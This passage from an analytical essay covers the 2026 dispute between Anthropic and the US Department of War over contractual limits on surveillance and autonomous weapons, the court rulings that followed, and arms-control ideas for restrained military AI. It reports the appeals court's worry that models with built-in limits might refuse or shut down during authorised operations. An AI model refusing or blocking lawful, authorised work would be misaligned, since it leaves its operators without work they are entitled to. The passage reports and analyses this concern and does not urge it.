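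Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that current AI isn't reliable enough to run them.

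The department held that a supplier shouldn't restrict lawful military operations. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two limits concerned only broad areas of use.

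Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models might shut down during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

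On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Amodei's argument about weapons is compatible with complete loyalty, since a government doesn't want weapons that hit the wrong target. His argument about surveillance goes further, because following it would stop the government from doing some things that the law allows. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.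 But if a company refuses to sell something, the government can buy it elsewhere, unless no other supplier's product is good enough.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But replacing Claude took time, and the California court noted reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. A developer with a better model therefore has some bargaining power, at least until its competitors catch up. But a government may have other ways to get what it wants. Before the February deadline, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

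The dispute is a limited test of restrained AI, because the limits on military use were terms in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or switch off a model it had delivered. If North's AI had only contractual limits, they would do little to reassure South, since North could break them in secret. South would want limits built into the AI itself. But the appeals court's majority worried about built-in limits, since a model that won't do some things might fail its own side in battle.

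Neither of Anthropic's limits would stop a government from starting a war. The contract terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. North's ministers could accept both limits and still order an AI to help them seize the strip, as long as people controlled the weapons.

### Restraining the principals

North's ministers may reject a restrained AI because South's might not be restrained. Arms control addresses this by limiting both governments at once, without requiring their AIs to be less loyal. In the earlier first-strike example, no split would hold if the first attacker won 75% of the time, but an even split would hold at 65%. A treaty that removed the weapons best suited to surprise attacks could lower the first attacker's chances from 75% to 65%, and two loyal AIs would then have no reason to break the peace.

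Each side must also have a reason not to cheat. Suppose North would gain 10 by secretly keeping some of the banned weapons, but would lose 30 if South caught it and left the treaty. North does better to comply if its chance of being caught is above 25%, because at 25% the expected gain from cheating (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30). Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but cheating must leave evidence they can find.

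*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* models AI arms control on nuclear treaties. Inspectors enforcing a US–Soviet ban on certain missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The paper points out that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI is dangerous. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons, and AI may change substantially during negotiations.

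For these reasons, the paper suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control. It recommends starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. North and South could, for example, tell each other which military decisions they have given to AI. They could also limit the drones and launchers their AIs control, which inspectors can count more easily than they can judge software. A rule that a person must approve every strike would be harder to check, but if both sides followed it, neither would fall behind the other by waiting for its ministers to approve a strike.

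A treaty could also require both sides to use AIs with the same limits. North's ministers would then have less reason to switch to an unrestrained product, and South would have less opportunity to exploit North's restraint. If the AIs treated the treaty as law, a minister who wanted to cheat would have to find other help. But the governments could let the treaty lapse, as the United States and Russia did in February 2026 with New START, which had limited their nuclear warheads.
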